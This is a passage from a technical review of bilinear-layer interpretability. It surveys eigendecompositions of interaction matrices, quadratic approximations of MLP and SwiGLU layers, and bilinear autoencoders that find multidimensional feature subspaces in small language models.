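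Still, a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained, so two eigenvectors can't replace the full computation.

### The effect of SAE training time

The result also depends on how long the SAE trains. The table gives the full figures for the five SAEs that Pearce and colleagues trained on layer 12 of the largest model, with two eigenvectors per feature.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
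|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

("Loss recovered" measures how much of the language model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output.)

With more training, the mean correlation more than tripled, while the usual measures of SAE quality improved by only about 10%, so reconstruction error alone isn't enough to tell whether an SAE has been trained enough. The features of SAEs with less training fell into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low. In the SAEs with more training, the distribution shifted toward high correlations and the two groups merged. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near the end of training.

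One explanation is that the SAE's encoder vectors gradually converge to directions that the layer computes in a simple way, which would be an encouraging sign that such directions are real. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't show where the correlation would level off, since the last doubling still raised it by 0.07. These SAEs had four times as many features relative to the layer's output size as those in the main experiment, so their correlations aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages.

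### What the correlations leave out

Measuring only active inputs misses false alarms, in which the truncated sum is large but the feature is inactive. In the AND example, suppose the two features always appear in equal amounts a when both are present. The correct output is a², and the positive eigenvector alone also gives a², so the correlation on active inputs is 1. But the truncated version also responds when only one feature is present, and the correct output is then zero.

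Pearce and colleagues chose active inputs because they wanted to explain large activations, and they consider the variation on inactive inputs mostly noise. This is reasonable for finding out what activates a feature, but explaining a feature accurately also means explaining why it is inactive on most inputs. For the negation feature, including the inactive inputs lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.66.

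Correlation also ignores the scale of the approximation and any constant offset. A truncated sum that was always half the correct value would still have a correlation of 1 with it. Such an error could matter a lot inside the SAE, where only the 30 strongest features for each token stay active. If truncation shrinks some features more than others, the wrong ones may stay active.

A more direct test would replace the layer's output with one computed from the truncated matrices and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. Pearce and colleagues did the equivalent for images by measuring the accuracy of truncated classifiers. For the language models, they report only correlations, so it isn't known how many eigenvectors per feature a working model would need.

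### Later evidence

Few researchers have followed up on these results. In an August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues count only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability, including the October 2024 paper. No independent group appears to have fully replicated the truncation tests on digits and SAE features.

In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) trained digit classifiers with a modified gated layer and decomposed its weights as if it were bilinear. For the digits 5 to 9, the first few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Over five runs, the most important eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of ordinary bilinear models. This supports the finding that digit classifiers have a few dominant eigenvectors, but Abohwo and Mosen didn't measure the accuracy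 of truncated models. They also trained with input noise and weight decay, so they didn't test whether the pattern depends on regularization.

A task with more structure needs more dimensions. Nema and colleagues trained bilinear networks to multiply two numbers modulo 97 and examined the table of scores for each answer. After subtracting the row and column means, they needed about 25 dimensions to capture 90% of the sum of squared singular values. They take this as evidence that the networks found a low-rank structure in the multiplication table.

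However, for any answer except 0, a table with a 1 for every correct pair of numbers and a 0 elsewhere doesn't have low rank. Nearly all its singular values are equal, so capturing 90% would take about 86 dimensions. A network can use fewer because it only has to give the correct answer the highest score, and the scores of the wrong answers can vary. The 25 dimensions also describe the size of the learned scores rather than the network's accuracy, which might be preserved with fewer dimensions or require more.

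## 2024–2025: applying the method to layers that are not bilinear

In the SwiGLU layers that most large language models use, no single matrix gives the output along a chosen direction for every input. Researchers have therefore tried fine-tuning a pretrained model until its layers are bilinear, fitting a quadratic function to an existing layer, and training new models with an activation function meant to keep the weights similar to those of a bilinear layer.

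### What the weights of a gated layer still determine

For a bilinear layer, half the Hessian of the output along u is the interaction matrix Q. For a gated layer, whose neurons compute (w_h·x)σ(v_h·x), it is

Q(x) = Σ_h α_h [½σ′(v_h·x)(w_h v_hᵀ + v_h w_hᵀ) + ½σ″(v_h·x)(w_h·x) v_h v_hᵀ].

Shi and Fu (2026) use this formula in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* to recover a layer's weights from its outputs. When the layer has an activation function, the matrix and its eigenvectors depend on the input x. Without one, σ′ is 1 and σ″ is 0, so the formula reduces to Q.

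Still, part of a SwiGLU layer is exactly bilinear. Its activation function, called Swish or SiLU, can be written as

z·sigmoid(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2).

Reversing the sign of z reverses the first term but not the second. If the layer has no biases, as in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Shi and Fu examined, it follows that

f(x) + f(−x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

For example, the neuron x₁·Swish(x₂) gives 0.731 at (1, 1) and 0.269 at (−1, −1), which add up to x₁x₂ = 1. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) contains a proof of the one-dimensional case, which also holds for a ReLU gate.

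The eigenvectors of the ordinary Q therefore explain the sum of the layer's outputs for an input and its negative. In the blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc.*, guydar suggests applying the bilinear analysis to unmodified SwiGLU layers, without having tested it. An appendix argues that if a direction x produces a strong output in the bilinear layer, then x or −x produces at least half that output in the SwiGLU layer. The proof assumes inputs with extremely large norm, but the identity above gives the same result for inputs of any norm.

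The guarantee is weak, however. Q doesn't show which of the two signs gives the strong output, and it can miss strong outputs altogether. Consider a layer with a ReLU gate that computes

x₁ReLU(x₂) − x₂ReLU(x₁).

Without the ReLUs the two terms cancel, so Q is zero even though the gated layer outputs 1 at (1, −1). Symmetrization treats w_h and v_h as interchangeable, which they are not in a gated layer.

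### Fine-tuning the gate away

In October 2024, Pearce and colleagues converted a pretrained language model into one with bilinear layers. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β:

Swish_β(z) = z·sigmoid(βz) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(βz/2).

At β = 1 this is the usual function. At β = 0 only z/2 remains, and the factor of ½ can go into P. With fixed weights, lowering β would leave the bilinear part of the layer unchanged and gradually remove the rest, so the weights have to adapt to compensate.

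Pearce and colleagues used TinyLlama-1.1B, which had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million with β at 0. Because this text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, they compared the result with a copy trained on the same text with β fixed at 1. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the copy's, making its perplexity about 5% higher.

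This is a small loss for a conversion that used one GPU and about 0.01% as many tokens as the original training. The gap was still shrinking. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule and expect a better schedule or longer training to narrow it further.

The fine-tuning seems essential. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, though never below about −0.28. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that setting these small negative values to zero in every MLP layer of gated language models, without retraining, made the models stop working. Removing a matching amount of positive values at random had the same effect. Pretrained models evidently tolerate little interference with all their gates at once, and dropping the tanh term is a much larger change than either of these.

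After conversion, the eigendecomposition of each MLP layer is exact again, but it describes the new model. A similar loss doesn't show that the two models use the same mechanisms, so the decomposition may not explain why the original TinyLlama made a particular prediction. For example, each converted layer gives the same output for x and −x, which the original layers generally did not, so the converted model must find another way to do anything that relied on that difference. Pearce and colleagues don't show any eigenvectors of the converted model, so their experiment supports the claim that conversion is feasible but doesn't test whether the result is interpretable.

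### Fitting a quadratic function

One can also leave the model unchanged and approximate its layers. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (February 2025), Belrose and Rigg derive the quadratic function that approximates a given MLP or gated layer with the smallest mean squared error. This function depends on the distribution of inputs, which they assume is Gaussian because a Gaussian adds the least information beyond a mean and a covariance.

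Start with a linear fit. Ordinary regression needs the covariance between each input x_j and the output of each neuron. For a standard neuron φ(y), with y = w·x + b, Stein's lemma gives

Cov(φ(y), x_j) = Cov(y, x_j) E[φ′(y)].

An average over hundreds of input dimensions thus becomes an average over the single number y. For ReLU, φ′ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so E[φ′(y)] is the probability that the neuron is active. If the neuron has no bias and the inputs have mean zero, that probability is ½, and the best linear approximation multiplies each of the neuron's input weights by ½.

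For the quadratic fit, Belrose and Rigg add every product x_i x_j to the list of inputs and run the regression again. This requires averages such as E[φ(y)x_i x_j], which they also reduce to one-dimensional integrals by splitting each input into a part that y predicts and a remainder independent of y. The same method covers gated layers.

Applying Stein's lemma twice shows that the fitted interaction matrix is the average of Q(x), half the Hessian, over the assumed Gaussian. For a gated layer without biases, Q(x) + Q(−x) = Q, where Q is the matrix built directly from W and V. If the inputs have mean zero, the average is exactly Q/2, whatever their covariance, so the fitted matrix has the same eigenvectors as Q. The fit also includes a separate linear part.

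These eigenvectors may explain only part of a neuron's output. For a neuron with a ReLU gate, perpendicular w and v, and standard Gaussian inputs, a short calculation shows that the quadratic part accounts for 50% of the output's variance and the linear part for another 32%. No quadratic function can capture the remaining 18%.

### The result on MNIST

There are d(d+1)/2 pairwise products of d inputs, including squares, or 307,720 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The regression requires the covariance of every product with every other, a matrix of about 95 billion entries, which is too large for the memory of an H100 GPU. The time to solve the equations is proportional to the cube of the number of products, so it grows as d⁶.

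If the pixels are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, this matrix is diagonal and the problem is easy to solve. Belrose and Rigg used a more realistic distribution, a mixture of Gaussians with the mean and covariance of each digit class. The exact solution for the mixture was intractable, so they started with the solution for independent pixels and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The MNIST approximations are therefore not strictly in closed form, but they should be close to the best fit because every local minimum of the problem is a global minimum.

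The network was a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. Belrose and Rigg measured this on samples from the mixture, not on real digits, though they report that people find the two hard to tell apart.

This high figure may reflect the use of ReLU as much as what the network learned. For a single ReLU neuron with no bias and standard Gaussian input, the best quadratic fit explains 96.7% of the variance, and the best linear fit explains 73%. The change during training is more informative. Between roughly 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear fit became much worse while the quadratic fit stayed nearly as good, apparently because the network was learning to use pairs of pixels.

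Belrose and Rigg tested whether the approximation captures what the network relies on by removing pixel directions from every test image. They found these directions by computing the singular value decomposition of the linear coefficients, which form a matrix with 784 rows and ten columns, one for each digit. Removing the four strongest directions reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten left it close to chance, even though people could still read the digits.

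This is strong evidence for the linear part, but the attack didn't use the eigenvectors. Belrose and Rigg also show pictures of the top eigenvector for the digit 3 at different stages of training. A recognizable 3 emerges from noise, is clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, and later develops artifacts as the network overfits. The pictures suggest that the eigenvectors of a fitted matrix can resemble those of a bilinear layer. An equivalent causal test would remove or activate these eigenvectors in the original network.

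The fit can also overlook mechanisms that rarely activate, which loses some of the main advantage of working from weights. A ReLU neuron contributes to the fitted matrix in proportion to how often its input y is close to zero, where the function bends. If its threshold is four standard deviations from the mean, its contribution is about 3,000 times smaller than that of an otherwise identical neuron with its threshold at the mean. A hidden trigger like the black diamond in the house-number classifier could depend on such a neuron, and it would barely show in the fitted matrix.

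### Changing the activation function

Abohwo and Mosen proposed a third approach in September 2025. They wanted a gated layer that trains as well as SwiGLU but whose weights can still be decomposed. Their activation function, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), is

σ(z) = (z − c·sgn(z)) / (1 + λ|z|),

where sgn(z) is the sign of z. They set λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01. Since c is so small, each neuron computes approximately

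(w_h·x)(v_h·x) / (1 + ½|v_h·x|).

This is the bilinear neuron divided by a number that grows with |v_h·x|, the size of the gate's input. The neuron is nearly bilinear when |v_h·x| is small, but its output is half the bilinear value when |v_h·x| is 2 and a fifth when it is 8. The division keeps large inputs from producing the very large outputs and gradients of a quadratic function.

On MNIST, SQS reached a final test loss of 0.083, compared with 0.143 for bilinear layers and 0.073 for SwiGLU, though all three had accuracies of about 97.8%. On children's stories, the three losses were within 0.005 of each other.

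Abohwo and Mosen then ignored the activation function, built the interaction matrices from W and V, and decomposed them. The pictures for digits and clothing were recognizable. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those from bilinear networks, and the similarity never fell below 0.5 for the others they compared. They chose the values of λ and c partly because these gave the most interpretable eigenvectors, so other values might give less interpretable ones.

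The matrix no longer represents the layer's function exactly, so these eigenvector activations don't add up to the logit. The division differs between neurons, so two neurons that cancel in the matrix may not cancel in the layer. With SQS in place of ReLU in the earlier example, the layer computes x₁σ(x₂) − x₂σ(x₁). Its matrix is again zero, but its output at (1, 4) is about −1.3.

Similar eigenvectors therefore show that training found similar combinations of W and V under both activation functions, but not that the eigenvectors explain the SQS network's decisions. They probably do if |v_h·x| is small for most neurons and images, because the layer is then almost bilinear. Abohwo and Mosen don't report these values. They also don't compare xᵀQx with the actual logits, which would be a more direct test.

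### Convolutional layers

Extending the method to convolutional networks is easier if they are trained with bilinear layers from the start, as Oozeer and colleagues did for the maze-solving agent described earlier. If we write each small patch of the image as a single vector, a bilinear convolution is an ordinary bilinear layer on that vector, and its eigenvectors are small filters, or *eigenfilters*. The decomposition is exact, and the bilinear agents performed about as well as ReLU versions in four video games.

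To choose an output direction, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect cheese at one position in the maze, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They used a singular value decomposition to separate the probe's weights into positions and channels. The strongest channel direction accounted for 30% of the variance, and it took 16 directions to reach 90%. In the bilinear layer before the probe, the top positive eigenfilter for the strongest direction responded most to the cheese but also to other patterns. The top negative eigenfilter reduced the response to those other patterns.

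The result is preliminary. Probes on the outputs of whole blocks were nearly perfect, but those outputs include a copy of the block's input. Probes on the bilinear convolutions inside the blocks had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 0 and 69%, so much of the information about the cheese seems to bypass the layers that the method explains. Oozeer and colleagues also found that the images that activated an eigenvector most strongly tended to be uninformative.

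### Pretrained language models

No published work appears to have tested the eigenvectors of a quadratic approximation in a large pretrained language model. Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work and warned that their method offers little if the best quadratic fit is poor.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It trained a simple switch to choose between an MLP layer and a linear replacement for each activation, and the switch sent a large fraction of activations to the linear version with almost no increase in perplexity. This is encouraging for low-order approximations in general, but less so for eigenvectors, which describe the quadratic part that these activations hardly need. The remaining activations matter more for this method, and they may require more than a quadratic function.

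Other methods are exact for one input at a time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to fix the gate of a SwiGLU layer at its value for a particular input, which makes the layer linear and reproduces its output for that input. The method works on pretrained models such as Llama 3.2, but finding the gate values requires running the model, and the matrix changes with the input. Sharkey hoped bilinear layers would avoid this circularity.

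Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues considered the same tradeoff in May 2026. They concluded that current standard networks don't seem to allow a practical similarity measure that depends on neither the data nor how the weights implement a function, so they trained modified networks.

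## 2025–2026: from single eigenvectors to subspaces

Quadratic forms can also describe the activations of an unmodified language model, whatever kind of layers produced them. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced the linear features of a sparse autoencoder with quadratic forms. In May 2026 they and two colleagues developed the idea further in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. In both papers, the eigenvectors of a form are the axes of a small subspace rather than individual features, and the researchers look at how activations are arranged within that subspace.

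### How a bilinear autoencoder works

The encoder is a bilinear layer. It computes a list of numbers called latents,

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx,

where x is an activation of the language model and Wᵢ is the interaction matrix for latent i. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then tries to rebuild x. The bilinear autoencoder tries to rebuild the matrix xxᵀ, which contains every pairwise product of the entries of x, as a weighted sum of the same matrices:

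xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ.

The advantage is that zᵢ is a linear function of the entries of xxᵀ. It equals ⟨Wᵢ, xxᵀ⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds the results. The whole autoencoder is therefore linear in these pairwise products and needs no activation function. But it can't distinguish x from −x, because both give the same xxᵀ.

For an activation with 1,024 entries, xxᵀ has over a million. The training procedure never has to write this matrix out, because the squared error expands to

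Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ − 2 Σᵢ zᵢ² + |x|⁴,

and the inner products ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ come directly from the weights. Training one of the 2026 autoencoders takes about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

With 8,192 latents for 524,800 distinct products, the autoencoder has to discard some information. A further penalty encourages each latent to be strongly active on only a few inputs. The penalty depends on the ratio of the sum of a latent's absolute activations to the square root of the sum of their squares, so shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't lower it.

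### Three priors

The 2026 paper compares three restrictions on the matrices Wᵢ, which it calls priors.

| Prior | Allowed matrices | Surfaces of constant activation |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | wwᵀ, for a single direction w | Two parallel planes, with a slab between them |
| Composite | Weighted sums of a few matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ | Ellipsoids or hyperboloids in a small subspace |
| Quadratic | Any symmetric matrix | Any quadric surface centered on the origin |

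An atomic latent computes (w·x)². It is weak inside a slab around the plane perpendicular to w and strong outside it, on both sides. A composite latent has ellipsoids or hyperboloids depending on the signs of its eigenvalues. If two perpendicular features are each present in an amount of 0 or 1, the sum of their squares is 2 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 detects the pair. The difference of the squares is positive only when the first feature is present without the second. (The paper also mentions paraboloids, but these aren't symmetric about the origin and would need a linear term.)

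The quadratic prior puts no limit on the rank of Wᵢ in theory, but in practice the researchers build each matrix from a shared set of 16,384 products of two dot products. The atomic latents in the paper's pseudocode are also products (l·x)(r·x) rather than exact squares, so they can have one positive and one negative eigenvalue, like a hidden neuron.

The paper argues that squared latents are naturally sparse. It calculates that for a random unit vector x with 1,024 entries, (w·x)² exceeds ½ about 10⁵⁶ times less often than w·x does. But this gap comes from using ½ as the threshold for both, since the square exceeds ½ only when |w·x| exceeds 0.71. If both thresholds corresponded to the same size of dot product, the squared latent would be active twice as often, because it responds to both signs.

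### Replacing perpendicular eigenvectors

The composite prior relaxes the requirement that made eigenvectors blend overlapping features. It writes each latent as

Wᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where the directions wⱼ come from a dictionary that all the latents share. Only 0.1% of the weights Cᵢⱼ can be nonzero, which is about 16 directions per latent on average, although some latents can use more than others. Nothing requires the directions to be perpendicular, and with 16,384 of them in 1,024 dimensions they couldn't all be.

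In the earlier example of aaᵀ + bbᵀ with a·b = 0.6, a composite latent can use a and b themselves instead of a + b and a − b, but that matrix alone doesn't determine them. A second latent might use the same directions with different weights, such as 3aaᵀ + bbᵀ. If v is perpendicular to b, both matrices send it to a multiple of a, and the second multiple is three times the first. If v is perpendicular to a, both send it to the same multiple of b. For any other v in the plane of a and b, the two results point in different directions, so we can find a and b from the two matrices together.

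Sharing directions between latents therefore provides information that a single interaction matrix lacks. This argument doesn't cover a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions, where the choice also depends on the limit on nonzero weights and isn't guaranteed to be unique.

### Eigenvectors as axes

After training, the researchers compute the eigenvectors of each composite latent's matrix, take the three whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude, and plot each activation x at the point (q₁·x, q₂·x, q₃·x). The axes are perpendicular, so the plot doesn't distort distances or angles within the subspace. If two of the eigenvalues are equal, a different choice of eigenvectors only rotates the plot.

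The plot also contains information that the latent's activation discards. Suppose that a set of tokens lies on a circle,

x = r(q₁ cos φ + q₂ sin φ),

and the latent is W = q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ. Its activation is r² everywhere on the circle, much like the output of Adelson and Bergen's energy model. The number r² shows that a token belongs to the set, but not where on the circle it lies. The angle φ, which might represent the digit in a number, is visible only in the plot. The 2026 paper states that a circle needs just one composite latent of rank two. That is enough to detect the circle, but rebuilding xxᵀ at every point takes three latents, because a symmetric two-by-two matrix has three independent entries.

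In the 2025 paper, each latent was a single product, and the researchers grouped the latents after training. They passed 16,384 latents through a bottleneck of 2,048 mixtures, looked for latents that the bottleneck tended to combine, and added together the ten strongest in a group. They tested this on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. In one plot, the first digits of years form a circle, and in another, different senses of "new" form a triangle.

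Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates. Most concepts looked linear, with a cloud of points near zero and one or a few arms extending from it, but roughly half the plots had some additional structure. They chose candidates whose latents interacted strongly, so this fraction isn't an estimate of how common such structure is.

The 2026 autoencoders learn the groups during training. An online viewer shows all 8,192 latents of an autoencoder trained on layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 (0.8B). One latent responds to references to the USA, with a separate cluster for each token in "U.S.", and another places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A third is positive for "for" in "for example" and negative for other uses of the word. The researchers selected six latents only by index, after excluding two that were active on most inputs. Two of the six were mainly linear, and four looked more like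 clusters.

The viewer heavily oversamples tokens with large activations, which makes shapes easier to see but leaves out most ordinary tokens. Three axes can also omit much of a latent, so the viewer shows what share of the total absolute eigenvalues they contain. A shared subspace doesn't always mean a shared concept. One unselected latent in the 2025 paper has words such as "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other. The researchers suspect that the two groups occupy the same subspace by coincidence.

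### Reconstruction and rank

On every second layer of Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), the quadratic autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite one and then the atomic one. The researchers report similar results for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, although errors were much higher on Llama, whose activations have twice as many entries.

They interpret the order as evidence that concepts occupy several dimensions. But one would expect the same order from the added flexibility alone, since each prior allows everything that the stricter one before it allows. A result from 2025 is more persuasive. Except in the first few layers, autoencoders that combined latents into a bottleneck of 2,048 mixtures had lower error than those that used all 16,384 latents separately, even though they had fewer numbers from which to rebuild the matrix.

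Most of the bilinear autoencoders also had lower error than an ordinary sparse autoencoder, after a correction for the different targets. But the comparison isn't at equal sparsity, because the ordinary autoencoder could use only 32 latents per token, while a bilinear autoencoder can use all of its latents at once. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the strongest bilinear latents, they needed more than 500 per token to get competitive results.

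The ranks of the latents depended heavily on the prior. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, whereas the latents of the quadratic autoencoder were consistently high-rank. A composite latent uses only about 16 directions on average, so its low rank is partly built in. As with weight decay in the digit classifiers, the training setup helps determine how many eigenvectors matter. Composite latents still allow better reconstruction than single directions despite this restriction, but that doesn't show that the model's own representations divide into five-dimensional pieces.

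### Agreement between autoencoders

The researchers compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, matching each latent with its closest counterpart. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces spanned by the full sets of latents agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity was similar. Between autoencoders with different priors, individual latents agreed even less, but the overall similarity remained high. In 2025, two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights had an overall similarity above 99%.

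Much of this follows from the algebra. If we replace the matrices Wᵢ with Σⱼ RᵢⱼWⱼ, where R is a rotation, the latents zᵢ rotate in the same way and the reconstruction Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ doesn't change. So the reconstruction error is the same for every rotation of the latents, just as an interaction matrix doesn't determine a unique basis for a degenerate eigenspace. Without the sparsity penalty and the limits on Wᵢ, training would amount to principal component analysis on the pairwise products, for which the best subspace is normally unique.

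The stable subspace is the set of all quadratic forms that 8,192 latents can express together, whereas each plot shows three dimensions of a single latent. Agreement above 90% on this subspace doesn't mean that another autoencoder would have a latent whose plot of years or drugs looks the same.

On the other hand, the figure of 15–50% may be too pessimistic about the pictures. For perpendicular directions of length one, aaᵀ + bbᵀ and aaᵀ − bbᵀ have a similarity of zero, yet they have the same plane as their eigenspace. A direct test would compare the eigenspaces of matched latents. The viewer already has a suitable measure, which it uses to find similar latents within one autoencoder, but neither paper applies it across training runs. (The formula printed in the 2026 paper for overall similarity would also change if one merely renumbered the latents. The 2025 version doesn't have this problem.)

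Many sets of latents may reconstruct the activations equally well. To choose between them, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose taking the set with the shortest description among those that are accurate enough. Suppose 50 latents each combine two directions from a shared set of 20. With 1,024 dimensions, storing the shared directions takes 20,480 numbers, plus a few to record which directions each latent uses and their weights. Storing two eigenvectors for each latent takes 102,400. By this measure, the shared directions would be the better description, even though they aren't perpendicular.

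Short descriptions aren't necessarily easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues count the difficulty of interpreting the parts separately from description length, and acknowledge that this difficulty depends on the person. Their guarantee that compression improves explanations holds only if the chosen encoding gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret. This has to be tested empirically for each encoding, and their paper is theoretical.

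### What the forms say about MLP weights

Dooms and Gauderis describe their subspaces as coming "directly and solely from the weights", but these are the autoencoder's weights, learned from millions of recorded activations. The matrices Wᵢ summarize what tends to occur in a layer's activations. Unlike the interaction matrices of a bilinear layer, they don't describe what the model computes from those activations. A mechanism that the training text never triggers could be missing from them.

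The experiments don't show that the model uses these subspaces either. A causal test would remove or change the part of an activation that lies in one of them and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Both papers leave this to future work.

For a model with bilinear layers, there would be a direct connection. If the autoencoder is trained on a layer's input, the layer's output along u is

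xᵀQx = ⟨Q, xxᵀ⟩ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ⟨Q, Wᵢ⟩.

Each latent then contributes separately, with a fixed weight that we can compute from Q and Wᵢ. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, we would need a term for every pair of active features. The approximation could still be poor, because an autoencoder that reconstructs xxᵀ well on average may lose the small part that xᵀQx depends on. Neither paper tries this, and it wouldn't work on Qwen's SwiGLU layers, which have no single Q.

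### Directions or subspaces?

Single directions are easier to name, remove or amplify than subspaces, and the evidence doesn't suggest that researchers should stop using them. Most of the concepts that Dooms and Gauderis inspected were still linear. The leading eigenvectors of the digit classifiers also agreed well between training runs, so they were reproducible without grouping.

Structure that looks multidimensional may also come from how single features combine. *PolySAE* (2026) keeps one direction per feature in the encoder and adds products of features to the decoder. It can represent "Starbucks" as an interaction between "star" and "coffee", where an ordinary sparse autoencoder would need a separate feature for the compound. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also uses one-dimensional units, splitting weight matrices into rank-one parts. In their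 toy model with more features than dimensions, the correct parts correspond to individual features, whose directions overlap.

The case for subspaces is strongest when a concept varies continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that ordinary sparse autoencoders split such a concept across many separate latents, each covering a small part of it. Each latent may be easy to describe, but a list of them doesn't show how the parts fit together. Rajan and Bialek had a similar reason for treating a neuron's whole quadratic form as its feature.

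*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also offers some theoretical support. It studies toy networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, and proves that when such a network's capacity is full, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of a matrix computed from the weights. The earlier example of three features at 120 degrees is a simple case, in which the plane contains all three features but its individual eigenvectors carry no information about them. This matrix describes how features share space, not how a bilinear layer combines its inputs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to interaction matrices.

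### Non-orthogonal decompositions of the bilinear tensor

No published work appears to have followed up Pearce and colleagues' suggestion of learning a sparse dictionary from the bilinear tensor itself. In February 2026, Nema and colleagues still used perpendicular eigenvectors. Tarasov and colleagues count two other works as substantive tensor interpretability research: PolySAE, which analyzes activations, and TensorLens, which writes a whole transformer as a single tensor that changes with the input.

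The hidden neurons already provide one non-orthogonal decomposition, but training optimizes them to make the layer accurate, not to give each neuron a single meaning.

The composite prior suggests a way to look for a better one. For many output directions u, one could fit the interaction matrices Q_u with

Q_u ≈ Σⱼ C_uj wⱼwⱼᵀ,

using a shared dictionary of directions and few nonzero weights. This would need no activations once the output directions were fixed, and directions that appear in many outputs would be natural candidates for features.

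Fitting could be difficult. Tarasov and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of rank-one terms needed to express a tensor is NP-hard in general, and that a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist. Directions that describe the weights concisely also may not be the ones that occur sparsely in real inputs.
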